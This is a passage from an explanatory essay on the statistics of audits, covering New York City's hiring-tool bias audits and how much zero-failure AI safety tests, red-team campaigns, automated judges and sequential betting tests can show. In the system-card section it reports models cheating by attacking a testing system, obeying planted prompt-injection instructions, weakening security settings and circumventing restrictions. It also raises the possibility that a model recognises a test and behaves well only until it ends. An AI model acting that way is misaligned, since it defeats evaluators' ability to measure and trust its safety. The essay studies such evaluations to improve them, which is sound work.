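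If a tool produces scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Employers often use a different cut-off. Suppose half of each group scores above the median, but only 12% of group A and 6% of group B reach the score that the employer requires for an interview. The published ratio of group B's rate to group A's is 1.00, but the ratio at the interview cut-off is 0.50.

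The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that the city adopted this rule because of concerns that low statistical power would distort results. But power depends mainly on the number of people in a group, not on their share of the data. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could exclude a group of 1,900, which is enough to detect a gap of a little over 3 points with 80% power. In an audit of 500, the auditor would have to include a group of 10, for which the minimum detectable effect is more than 40 points. A rule based on the minimum detectable effect would exclude fewer large groups and give readers a better warning about small ones.

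DCWP also lets auditors pool data from several employers, even if those employers used the tool for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed some data or is using the tool for the first time. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to merge all the data before calculating the ratios.

If there are too few records for a "statistically significant bias audit", the auditor can use test data instead. DCWP has not defined that phrase, and it is confusing because significance is a property of a result, which an auditor cannot know before running the test. The auditor needs to know whether the records give enough power to detect a gap worth knowing about. DCWP also has not set any requirements for the test data, beyond asking the auditor to explain where they came from. An employer that does not collect demographic data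 can therefore avoid an audit of its real decisions.

### What the published audits measured

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. This took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address.

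In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios were all for racial groups or combinations of race and sex, not for sex alone. A single audit can contain dozens of ratios, some for very small groups, and the four-fifths rule often flags such groups by chance, so the ratios do not show that half the tools were unfair or that the others were fair. A published audit must state the number of applicants in each group, so a reader can usually calculate a confidence interval, but few job applicants will do so.

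Three quarters of the reports used records of real decisions, and 16% used test data. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

An audit of randomly generated scores has no power to detect a fault in the tool, however large the sample, because the tool did not produce the scores. With 1,000 invented applicants in each of two groups, the ratio of scoring rates would almost never fall below 0.8 by chance, so the tool would almost always pass, even if it rejected every woman. Inventing more applicants would only make that result look more precise.

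Some reports from different employers contained identical results, which Gerchick and colleagues call "silent duplicates". Nearly all of them concerned tools from the vendor HireVue, and one firm conducted all of these audits. A plausible explanation is that the audits pooled data from several employers, which is lawful. But five clean reports based on the same data provide only as much evidence as one audit, and may contain almost no information about four of the employers.

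Several vendors and auditors drew broad conclusions. One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards even when most applicants' demographic information was missing. A dashboard based entirely on test data showed every result in green. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

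### Bounds for missing applicants

In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Under the law, auditors state how many such people there are and leave them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could change each published ratio. If x applicants are missing, and all of them might belong to the group in question, its true selection rate lies between

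selected/(known + x) and (selected + x)/(known + x).

The lower limit is the selection rate if the tool rejected every missing applicant, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the selection rate of the most selected group gives bounds on the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool selects 400 of 800 applicants known to belong to group A (50%) and 90 of 200 known to belong to group B (45%). The published ratio of B's selection rate to A's is 0.90. Another 100 applicants did not state their group. If all of them belong to group B, its selection rate could range from 30% (90/300), if none of them were selected, to 63% (190/300), if all of them were. The ratio could then be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27.

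The missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they have the same group mix as the rest, 20 of them belong to group B. Group B's selection rate is then between 90/220 and 110/220. With group A still at 50%, the ratio is between 0.82 and 1.00.

| Assumption about the 100 missing applicants | Possible selection rates for group B | Possible ratios of group B's rate to group A's |
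|---|---|---|
| All belong to group B | 30% to 63% | 0.60 to 1.27 |
| 20 belong to group B | 41% to 50% | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| Any mix of the two groups, but the tool selected 48 of them | 36% to 56% | 0.68 to 1.19 |

The last row uses information the employer already has, namely which of the applicants of unknown race the tool selected. In the worst case for group B, all 52 rejected applicants belong to group B and all 48 selected ones to group A. Group B's rate is then 90/252 and group A's is 448/848, which gives a ratio of 0.68 instead of 0.60. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report selection rates for people of unknown race or sex, partly because this can tighten the bounds, but Local Law 144 does not require it.

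For the audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. The figure fell to 28% if the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, which the researchers doubt is true in practice. Even the 28% allows for the possibility that the tool rejected all the missing members of a group. The 70% is best read as a measure of how little the published ratios can rule out, not as an estimate of how many tools are unfair.

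A few missing applicants can greatly affect the results for a small group. In the example, 26 missing applicants out of more than 1,000 would be enough to bring the lower bound for group B below 0.8. Many audits had few or no Native Hawaiian or Native American applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found that even slight gaps in the data could make almost any ratio possible for these groups.

Unlike a confidence interval, these bounds do not narrow as the sample grows. If every count in the example were 100 times larger, sampling error would almost vanish, but the ratio could still be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. The auditor can reduce this uncertainty only by learning more about the missing people, for example by surveying a random sample of them. The auditor should clear a tool only if the lower bound is within the tolerance after allowing for sampling error.

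### Unpublished audits and weak enforcement

The published audits may also be skewed towards favourable results. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching for the documents that Local Law 144 requires. Among 391 employers, they and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Wright and colleagues could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. An employer with no report may not use such a tool, consider its tool exempt, or have decided not to publish. The researchers call this situation "null compliance".

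Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8. This is compatible with the much higher figure from Gerchick and colleagues because they counted audits with at least one low ratio. The reports averaged about 30 ratios each, so a few low ratios can be spread over many reports.

Some evidence suggests that employers withhold bad results. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. Some said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. One employer took down a report that contained ratios below 0.8, though its reason is unknown. Employers have a financial incentive to withhold bad results, since Wright and colleagues calculate a maximum fine of $547,500 a year for failing to publish, and a discrimination case could cost far more.

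Withholding audit results can make a whole market look better than it is. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 of them receive a ratio below 0.8. If the other 60 all publish but only 10 of the 40 do, 14% of the published audits will show a low ratio, compared with 40% of all audits. Better statistics within individual audits would not correct this. Requiring each audit to be registered with the city before it begins would at least reveal how many were missing.

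The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached DCWP. The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same set. If most of those were real, the department's check had very low power, and its 31 clean results were no reason for reassurance. DLA Piper reports that DCWP agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

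In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still listed the original duties to audit, publish and notify. By November the department had more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement should make more audits public. But an employer can satisfy the law with a pooled ratio that barely reflects its own decisions, so inspectors who check only for compliance would still accept audits that had almost no chance of finding a fault.

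## What a safety test with no failures shows

Hiring audits compare groups, but a safety test of a language model usually measures how often one model does something harmful. The auditor sends the model requests for dangerous help, or sets it tasks in which it could cheat or deceive, and counts the failures. For recent models the count is often zero. The auditor can still calculate which failure rates would have made that result likely.

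### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a model fails on a share p of requests of some kind, and the auditor tests n of them independently. The model passes each one with probability 1 − p, so

chance of a clean sheet = (1 − p)ⁿ.

AdvBench contains 520 harmful requests. A model that fails on average once in 100 requests would get through all 520 without a failure only 0.5% of the time, but a model that fails once in 1,000 would do so 59% of the time.

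To find the upper confidence bound, the auditor looks for the failure rate at which a clean sheet would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 520 prompts the bound is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n. Kaur credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 prompts with no failures, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

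A single failure in 520 prompts raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.57% to about 0.9%. An auditor who dismisses that failure as a fluke therefore changes the bound only modestly, but also hides the fact that the model can fail.

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent and represent the requests being studied. The conclusion is weaker if the prompts share templates or differ from those in real use, for the reasons given earlier.

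### Fifty clean cells

Suppose an auditor spreads 2,000 prompts evenly over 50 combinations of language and hazard, and the model fails on none. The 95% upper confidence bound on the overall failure rate is 0.15%. But each combination has only 40 prompts, so the bound for each is 7.2%. If the model's true failure rate on one combination were 2%, it would still have a 45% chance of passing all 40 prompts.

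Both bounds are correct, but the pooled bound limits only the average failure rate over the mix of prompts in the test. If the model fails on 5% of medical questions in Thai and never elsewhere, its average failure rate is 0.1%, well within the pooled bound. Assessing the risk to Thai speakers with medical questions requires the bound for that cell.

If the test finds no failures in any of the 50 cells, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that no cell has a failure rate above 7.2%. This single claim needs no correction for multiple comparisons, as in a hiring audit where every cell has to pass, but a list of bounds for only the cells without failures would need one. Lowering every cell's bound to 1% would take 14,950 prompts in total.

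Evaluations vary widely in how much they can show about one cell. For *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government AI institutes tested two models in ten languages on five hazards. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) covers 335 risks in four languages, with two prompts for each combination. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) used 300 harmful requests in each of 59 languages, all wrapped in jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) used 75 prompts in each of six languages. The table shows what a clean result in one cell would establish.

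| Cell | Prompts | Upper bound if clean | Chance that a 2% failure rate looks clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59-language test: one language | 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Government test: jailbreaking in one language | 251 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Government test: privacy in one language | 148 | 2.0% | 5% |
| Government test: violent crime in one language | 100 | 3.0% | 13% |
| Six-language test: one language | 75 | 3.9% | 22% |
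| 335-risk test: one risk in all four languages | 8 | 31% | 85% |
| 335-risk test: one risk in one language | 2 | 78% | 96% |

The government test found many failures. On average, human reviewers judged 85% of one model's responses acceptable and 74% of the other's. Some of its cells were smaller than the table indicates, because some languages had only partial translations. The Cantonese privacy cell had 48 prompts, so even a result with no failures would only put an upper bound of 6% on the failure rate, and nobody tested violent crime in Cantonese. Some prompts were also harmless, which gave the models fewer chances to fail.

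GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had no failures on the 2,680 prompts of *AIR-BENCH Live*. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.11% if all the prompts are pooled, or 0.9% if each risk counts as one independent trial because its prompts are so similar. But the developers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model, so the result is evidence about the filters, not about how either model would respond to a request that got past them. A filter that blocked all requests, including harmless ones, would have scored the same.

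A test with no failures in English is also weak evidence about safety in other languages. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, the small model Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts, but gave between five and eight when the same prompts were translated into each of the other languages. The paper pools those languages (35 unsafe responses out of 375) and finds a significant difference from English (p = 0.0013). This calculation treats translations of the same prompt as independent, which overstates the evidence if the same few prompts failed in every language.

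Comparing each translation with its English original avoids the problem. In every pair where the results differed, the translation failed and the original passed. If language had no effect, the probability of this happening in all k such pairs would be 0.5ᵏ, which is 3% for the five pairs in Tagalog and 0.4% for the eight in Swahili. The Swahili result remains significant after a correction for testing five languages.

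### When a clean sheet is strong evidence

An upper bound does not tell readers how far to change their minds. Kaur calculates this with a likelihood ratio, the same kind of multiplier that showed how little a 50-person hiring audit should move a reader. She compares a worrying failure rate p with an acceptable rate half as high. A clean sheet multiplies the odds of the worrying rate by

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

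If there is exactly one failure, the multiplier is about twice as large, because a single failure is twice as likely per prompt at the higher rate. For 520 prompts, the multipliers are:

| Failure rates compared | After a clean sheet | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

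Suppose an auditor runs 500 tests to compare two possible failure rates. If the higher rate is 1%, the auditor would expect about five failures, so finding none is strong evidence for the lower rate. If the higher rate is 0.01%, the auditor would expect no failures at either rate, so finding none barely changes the odds.

Kaur finds that a test with no failures and a test with one failure are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13%. Below that rate, one failure is stronger evidence. Above it, no failures is stronger evidence, and she puts it at 1.4 times as strong when the higher rate is 1%. But at the rates in the first two rows, one failure also supports the safer hypothesis, because the higher rate would have produced more failures. A test with no failures is stronger evidence for the safer hypothesis than one failure is against it only when the higher rate is between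 about 0.13% and 0.27%.

The multiplier for one failure is at most 2 because one of the two failure rates is twice the other. Whatever the failure rate, one reproducible failure proves that the model can produce the harmful output, but no number of prompts without a failure can prove that it can't.

Rarer harms require larger samples. To cut the odds of the worrying rate tenfold, an auditor needs 458 prompts with no failures if that rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1% and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. Kaur derives the required reduction from how bad each kind of error would be. For example, a regulator might start with even odds and consider releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The test then has to cut the odds a hundredfold, which takes 915 prompts with no failures at 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

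If a test can include at most 100,000 prompts, even a result with no failures cannot halve the odds of a failure rate below about one in 72,000. Kaur argues that for any harm this rare, developers should stop enlarging benchmarks and rely on other evidence, such as a search directed at likely failures. She does not claim that any particular harm is this rare.

### Bounding one model and comparing two

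Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites. She took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed failure rates based on published estimates, mainly 1% for leading models and 8% for common kinds of harm. The table shows four of the suites, and its last column gives the power of a one-sided 5% test to detect that one model fails half as often as another.

| Suite | Prompts | Upper bound if clean | Chance that a 0.1% failure rate looks clean | Power to distinguish 1% from 0.5% |
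|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.2% | 78% | 15% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 67% | 19% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 59% | 23% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% | 59% |

These figures measure only the size of each suite, not its quality. The 250 XSTest prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur includes both because people cite all eight suites to support releasing a model.

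The table also shows that comparing two models' failure rates takes many more prompts than bounding one model's rate. If a model has no failures on 299 prompts, the auditor can bound its rate at 1%. To distinguish rates of 1% and 0.5% with 80% power, the auditor needs about 3,680 prompts for each model, because both failure counts are small and vary by chance. None of the eight suites is that large, but four of them have enough power to detect a drop from 8% to 4%.

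A test with no failures can therefore be good evidence that a new model's failure rate is low without showing that the model is safer than the old one. The old model would need at least six failures on the same prompts for a two-sided 5% test to indicate an improvement. Five would give a p-value of 0.06.

Kaur wrote partly to defend benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. She points out that after small clinical trials missed serious side effects, medicine kept using trials but began to require that they be large enough to support their claims. By her calculation, a developer whose model has no failures on AdvBench can claim that the odds of the model having a 1% failure rate have fallen more than tenfold. She calls this a stronger claim than any in current system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models' safety tests.

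Kaur's defence is sound for common failures if the prompts are a fair test. AdvBench is public, so a developer can train a model to refuse its prompts, deliberately or not. Kaur accepts that a model may learn to refuse particular phrasings and still comply when someone rewrites the request in the past tense or another language. In that case the tenfold figure would apply to AdvBench-style prompts and not to the harm itself.

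### Why a red-team campaign is one trial

Red-teamers are people or programs that try to make a model misbehave. They usually adapt, using each response to choose the next attempt. If an expert sends 100 messages this way, the messages are not independent trials, because one bad guess about the model's weaknesses can make all of them ineffective. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial would require starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared information. She thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her framework in their own favour by counting each message as a trial.

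One campaign can still be worth thousands of fixed prompts. Let q₁ be the chance that it finds a failure in an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it reports one in an acceptable model. If n separate campaigns find nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of

[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

In one of Kaur's illustrations, the red team reports a failure in 90% of campaigns against unsafe models (q₁) and 10% of campaigns against safe ones (q₀). A single clean campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.11. Getting the same reduction from fixed prompts would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure, if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%. If q₀ is 85% instead, a clean campaign multiplies the odds by only 0.67, because the red team nearly always reports a failure whether or not the model is safe. A high success rate against unsafe models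 is therefore not enough to make a campaign informative.

To estimate q₁, the evaluator needs positive controls, which are models known to have the fault. Without them, a clean campaign may mean only that the red team was unskilled. A few controls give limited assurance. If the red team finds the fault in all five of five control models, the zero-failure formula applied to its misses gives a lower bound of 55% for q₁. If acceptable models never trigger a report, a clean campaign might then only roughly halve the odds that the tested model has the fault.

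Controls can also be too easy to catch. A model that recognises a test and behaves well until it ends will be harder to catch than a control that does not. Kaur notes that the measured q₁ would then make a clean result seem like stronger evidence than it is.

### Harmful answers that the judge misses

Evaluators often use another language model to decide whether each response is harmful. If this judge catches only a share s of harmful responses, a clean sheet limits the rate of harm that the judge would detect, so the bound on all harm becomes

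(1 − 0.05^(1/n))/s.

If a test of 520 prompts finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful responses is 0.57% with a perfect judge and 0.82% with a judge that catches 70% of harmful responses. If the judge always misses one kind of harmful response, the test provides no bound on how often that kind occurs.

Such misses happened in the government test, where Vij and colleagues compared an automated judge with human reviewers in each language. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In the most common kind of disagreement, the model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the judge accepted the response because of the warning. For example, when asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, the model gave practical advice with some legal cautions. The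 judge accepted this response, but the human reviewer did not.

If people review only the responses that the judge flags, they can correct its false alarms but can't find the harmful responses it missed. They can also check a sample of the responses it passed, but even if all 100 in a sample are harmless, up to 3% of all passed responses could still be harmful, at 95% confidence. It is more efficient to test the judge on responses already known to be harmful. If it catches 50 out of 50, its detection rate for such responses is at least 94%, also at 95% confidence. These responses should be in the languages tested and include some that begin with warnings.

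The choice of judge can also change the measured failure rate. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, had two language models classify the same 35,005 responses as refusing, partly complying or complying. The two judges agreed on 89% of the responses, but one classified 5.6% as complying and the other 8.3%. An evaluator who switched judges between two versions of a model could therefore report a large change in safety that never occurred.

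Anthropic grades its tests of harmful requests strictly, sometimes failing a response for its procedural detail even though the response discourages drug use. Strict grading produces more failures, but it makes a result with no failures more informative. Kaur recommends more sensitive scoring because evaluators can often learn more by counting milder failures than by adding prompts.

### Asking the same question again

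Most benchmarks send each prompt once, although a model may refuse on one occasion and comply on the next. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (settings that control how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts were classified differently on different runs. Some of these changes were only between refusing and partly complying. When Larsen merged partial compliance with another category, the average across models fell from 25% to 18% or 11%, depending on which category it was merged with.

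Some of the variation came from the judge. When one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave exactly the same response to a prompt twice, the judge still classified the two differently 3.6% of the time.

A single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the prompt's most common classification 92.5% of the time. Agreement was 98.7% at the lowest temperature and 90.3% at the highest. Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt when temperatures vary, which raises agreement to 95%.

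The most common classification can hide rare failures, however, so it is the wrong measure for many safety tests. A prompt that produces a dangerous answer once in 20 attempts would count as safe, and three responses to it would all be refusals 86% of the time. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer needs 59 responses. To estimate an average failure rate, auditors usually learn more from testing new prompts than from repeating old ones, because responses to the same prompt are correlated. Repeats matter most when an attacker could try again. Among the prompts that had produced any compliance in Larsen's test, 69% were expected to do so within five attempts.

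Evaluators can account for this by reporting the chance of at least one failure in several attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 8.5% would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt. The 15-attempt figure is more relevant to the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

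Repeated sampling can also bound the probability of a harmful response to a single prompt. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled responses to a fixed prompt and found no harmful ones at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0. A test with no failures therefore applies only to the settings used, and developers often let customers change the temperature.

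### How developers report clean results

A reader needs the number of independent trials to interpret a test with no failures. In a preliminary review of nine documents that AI developers published between 2023 and 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and trials for a harm rate. None of the documents gave enough information to adjust for correlated responses.

More recent system cards are better in some respects. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra obeys restrictions and states that observing no failures "does not establish that the model will respect every restriction". It also ran the tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, which in effect served as a positive control. In one test, a model working on very hard hacking challenges could cheat by attacking part of the testing system. Sol did so in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In another, instructions planted on a message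 board encouraged the model to misbehave. Sol followed them 52% of the time and Astra never did. Even in just 20 independent runs, a model that misbehaved as often as Sol would almost certainly have failed at least once. The control is imperfect because Astra may be better than Sol at recognising a test.

Other zeros in the same card are harder to interpret. A table of harmful actions in simulated workplaces lists 0.0% for Astra in several categories but does not give the number of runs. One of Sol's figures is 0.2%, which implies at least 400 runs for that entry, because a single failure in fewer runs would have rounded to a higher figure. Suppose Astra also had 400 runs in each category. Sol weakened security settings in 8.1% of runs, so Astra's zero there would be convincing evidence of improvement. But Sol circumvented restrictions in only 0.4% of runs, and a model with that rate would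 have no failures in 400 runs 20% of the time.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 pools results for 16 kinds of harmful request in seven languages into one figure. Without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions), 94.67% of the model's responses were harmless, with a margin of error of 0.73 percentage points. The card does not give the number of prompts, but if this is an ordinary 95% margin, the data carry as much information as about 3,600 independent responses, or an average of about 32 for each combination of request type and language. Even if all 32 were harmless, the true failure rate for that combination could still be as high as 9%. Failure rates probably differ a great deal between combinations, since Anthropic attributes most of the decline in harmless responses from the previous model to requests about illegal drugs.

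The card also reports that Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless requests, with no margin of error, and calls this the lowest rate among recent models. The usual formula for a margin of error gives zero when there are no failures, so evaluators need the exact bound. If the test of harmless requests also amounted to 3,600 independent responses, the bound for Fable 5.1 would be 0.08%, and a model with Fable 5's rate of 0.01% would have had no refusals about 70% of the time. The result would then be good evidence that Fable 5.1 rarely refuses harmless requests, but almost no evidence that it refuses them less often than Fable 5.

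The card's results from outside testers have similar limitations. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to help exploit known software flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and did not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, although four sessions produced one with help from a weaker model. Dividing 3 by 6,500 would give an upper bound of about 0.05% on the failure rate, but that calculation assumes independent trials, and these testers adapted their requests as they went. It would be more useful to know how often the same testers find a jailbreak in a model that has one.

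Gray Swan's results for Fable 5.1 are easier to use because the card gives the counts. The automated attacker obtained useful information for none of 100 harmful queries and for two of 100 queries with both legitimate and harmful uses. If the harmful queries are independent, the upper bound on the attacker's success rate for queries like them is 3%.

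## Searching adaptively and estimating rare failures

Ruling out rare failures by random sampling can take tens of thousands of prompts, too many if the auditor pays for each query or a person has to judge each response. The auditor can instead search for failures, choosing each test based on earlier results, or estimate the failure rate indirectly with statistical methods designed for rare events.

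### What a search gains and loses

Suppose 1% of the questions that people ask a medical chatbot concern medicine doses for children. The chatbot answers half of these harmfully and never fails on anything else. A random sample of 100 questions has a 61% chance of containing no failures. An auditor who tries various topics, reaches children's doses after 20 questions and uses the other 80 on that topic will find about 40 failures.

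These failures reveal a serious fault, but they can't be used to estimate the average failure rate. The chatbot failed on 40% of the auditor's questions, compared with 0.5% of users' questions. To measure the failure rate on questions about children's doses, the auditor should draw a new random sample of them. If a search finds no failures, the zero-failure bound does not apply, just as it does not apply to a red-team campaign.

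Searching also invalidates ordinary p-values, which assume that the auditor fixed the number of cases in advance. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that developers often test as few as 10 to 50 cases and decide along the way which to add and when to stop. If an auditor tests a fair hiring tool at the 5% level and, after each clean result, collects another batch of the same size and retests all the data so far, the overall chance of wrongly flagging the tool rises above 5%.

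| Maximum number of checks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

With no limit on the number of checks, a false alarm is certain eventually. Deciding when to stop based on the results is called optional stopping, and it can also produce false clearances. If a tool's gap is exactly at the tolerance, an auditor who runs a non-inferiority test up to ten times and stops at the first pass will wrongly clear it about 17% of the time instead of 5%.

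### Testing by betting

An auditor can check the results after every case without inflating the false alarm rate by treating the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets all of their wealth on each result. They set the payouts so that their wealth cannot grow on average if the null hypothesis is true. If their wealth reaches 20, they reject the null at the 5% level.

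Suppose a standard requires the chatbot to answer at least 90% of questions acceptably in every sizeable group of questions. The auditor suspects that in some groups the figure is only 50%. The payout for each result is its probability under the auditor's suspicion divided by its probability under the standard. A harmful answer therefore multiplies wealth by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and an acceptable one multiplies it by 0.5/0.9 = 0.556. If the chatbot exactly meets the standard, the average multiplier is

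0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.556 = 1,

and if it does better, the average is below 1. In each round, the auditor chooses a group and draws a question from it at random.

| Round | Group | Answer | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doses for adults | Acceptable | 0.556 | 0.56 |
| 2 | Doses for children | Harmful | 5 | 2.78 |
| 3 | Doses for children | Acceptable | 0.556 | 1.54 |
| 4 | Doses for children | Harmful | 5 | 7.72 |
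| 5 | Doses for infants | Acceptable | 0.556 | 4.29 |
| 6 | Doses for infants | Harmful | 5 | 21.4 |

After six questions, the auditor can report that at least one of these groups falls below the standard, but not which one. The auditor switched groups twice based on earlier results and stopped as soon as they could report a problem. Neither choice affects the guarantee, because every bet was fair when the auditor placed it.

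If the null is true, an auditor who stops when wealth reaches 20 will do so in at most 5% of audits. This is because average wealth never exceeds the initial 1 under any stopping rule, and a record of wealth with this property is called an e-process. If wealth reached 20 more than 5% of the time, those audits alone would bring the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1. This result is called Ville's inequality. As *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains, choosing when to quit cannot make a fair game favourable. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) emphasises that wealth must not fall below zero. Without that condition, a gambler with unlimited credit could double the bet after every loss until a win came.

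Being free to stop at any time reduces the test's power. If the auditor had planned exactly six questions from one group, three harmful answers would have given a p-value of 0.016, while the betting result is equivalent to 1/21.4, or 0.047. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows why the limit of 20 is stricter than necessary when the number of observations is limited. In this example, a chatbot that exactly meets the standard would trigger a report within six questions only 2.2% of the time.

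An auditor who bets poorly can miss a real fault. Suppose the chatbot answers 80% of questions acceptably in the group the auditor has chosen, so it fails twice as often as the standard allows. An auditor who bets on 50% will usually lose wealth, whereas betting on 80% would bring their wealth to 20 after about 70 questions on average. Wealth below 20 is therefore not evidence that the system meets the standard.

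### Betting on a gap between two groups

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, had already used this approach to compare groups. In each round, the auditor observes one decision from each group and multiplies their wealth by

1 + λ × (decision for A − decision for B),

where a selection counts as 1, a rejection counts as 0, and λ, between −1 and 1, sets the size and direction of the bet. If the tool selects both groups at the same rate, the difference averages zero and wealth does not grow on average.

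With λ = 0.2, wealth rises by 20% when the tool selects only the person from group A, falls by 20% when it selects only the person from group B, and otherwise stays the same. This is the best fixed bet against the earlier hiring tool, which selects 50% of group A and 40% of group B. Wealth reaches 20 after about 300 pairs on average, though the number varies widely. An ordinary one-sided test also needs about 300 people per group for 80% power. The auditor doesn't know the best λ in advance, so Chugg and colleagues adjust it after each round, and reaching 20 then usually takes more pairs.

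The auditor can allow a tolerance by subtracting it from the difference and playing two games, one for a gap in each direction. They report a violation if wealth in either game reaches 40, which keeps the combined false-alarm rate at 5%.

Chugg and colleagues compared betting with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. The ordinary tests occasionally found a gap sooner, but only with a false-alarm rate of around half. Reducing the significance level at each check fixed the false-alarm rate in most settings but delayed detection. Betting also works when the model changes during the audit, so it is well suited to monitoring a system in use. In one experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, and the method detected the change.

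*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) extends betting tests to many streams of data. A simple way is to split the initial stake equally among the cells. With 20 cells, the combined wealth reaches 20 times the initial stake if one cell's share grows 400-fold, even if the auditor loses everything in the others. Requiring 400-fold growth in one cell is as strict as a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, but the auditor can also reach the same total by combining moderate gains from several cells.

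All these tests start from the assumption that the system is fair. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tried a different sequential test that can end in a violation, a pass or an inconclusive result. They audited income-prediction models with a tolerance of 5 percentage points and up to 4,000 queries. When the selection rates of men and women differed by 17 percentage points, the test found the violation in all 20 runs for each model, after about 200 queries on average. When the gap was about 9 points, it needed about 2,400 queries, and 25% to 30% of runs were inconclusive.

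For two models with gaps of about 8 points in true positive rates, 70% and 80% of runs were inconclusive. No run passed a model that violated the tolerance, but Pitsiorlas and colleagues borrowed their stopping limits from a simpler test and do not claim exact error rates. Access to the models' raw scores cut the 2,400 queries to about 700, but the gap in average scores can differ from the gap in decisions.

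### When a search can clear a system

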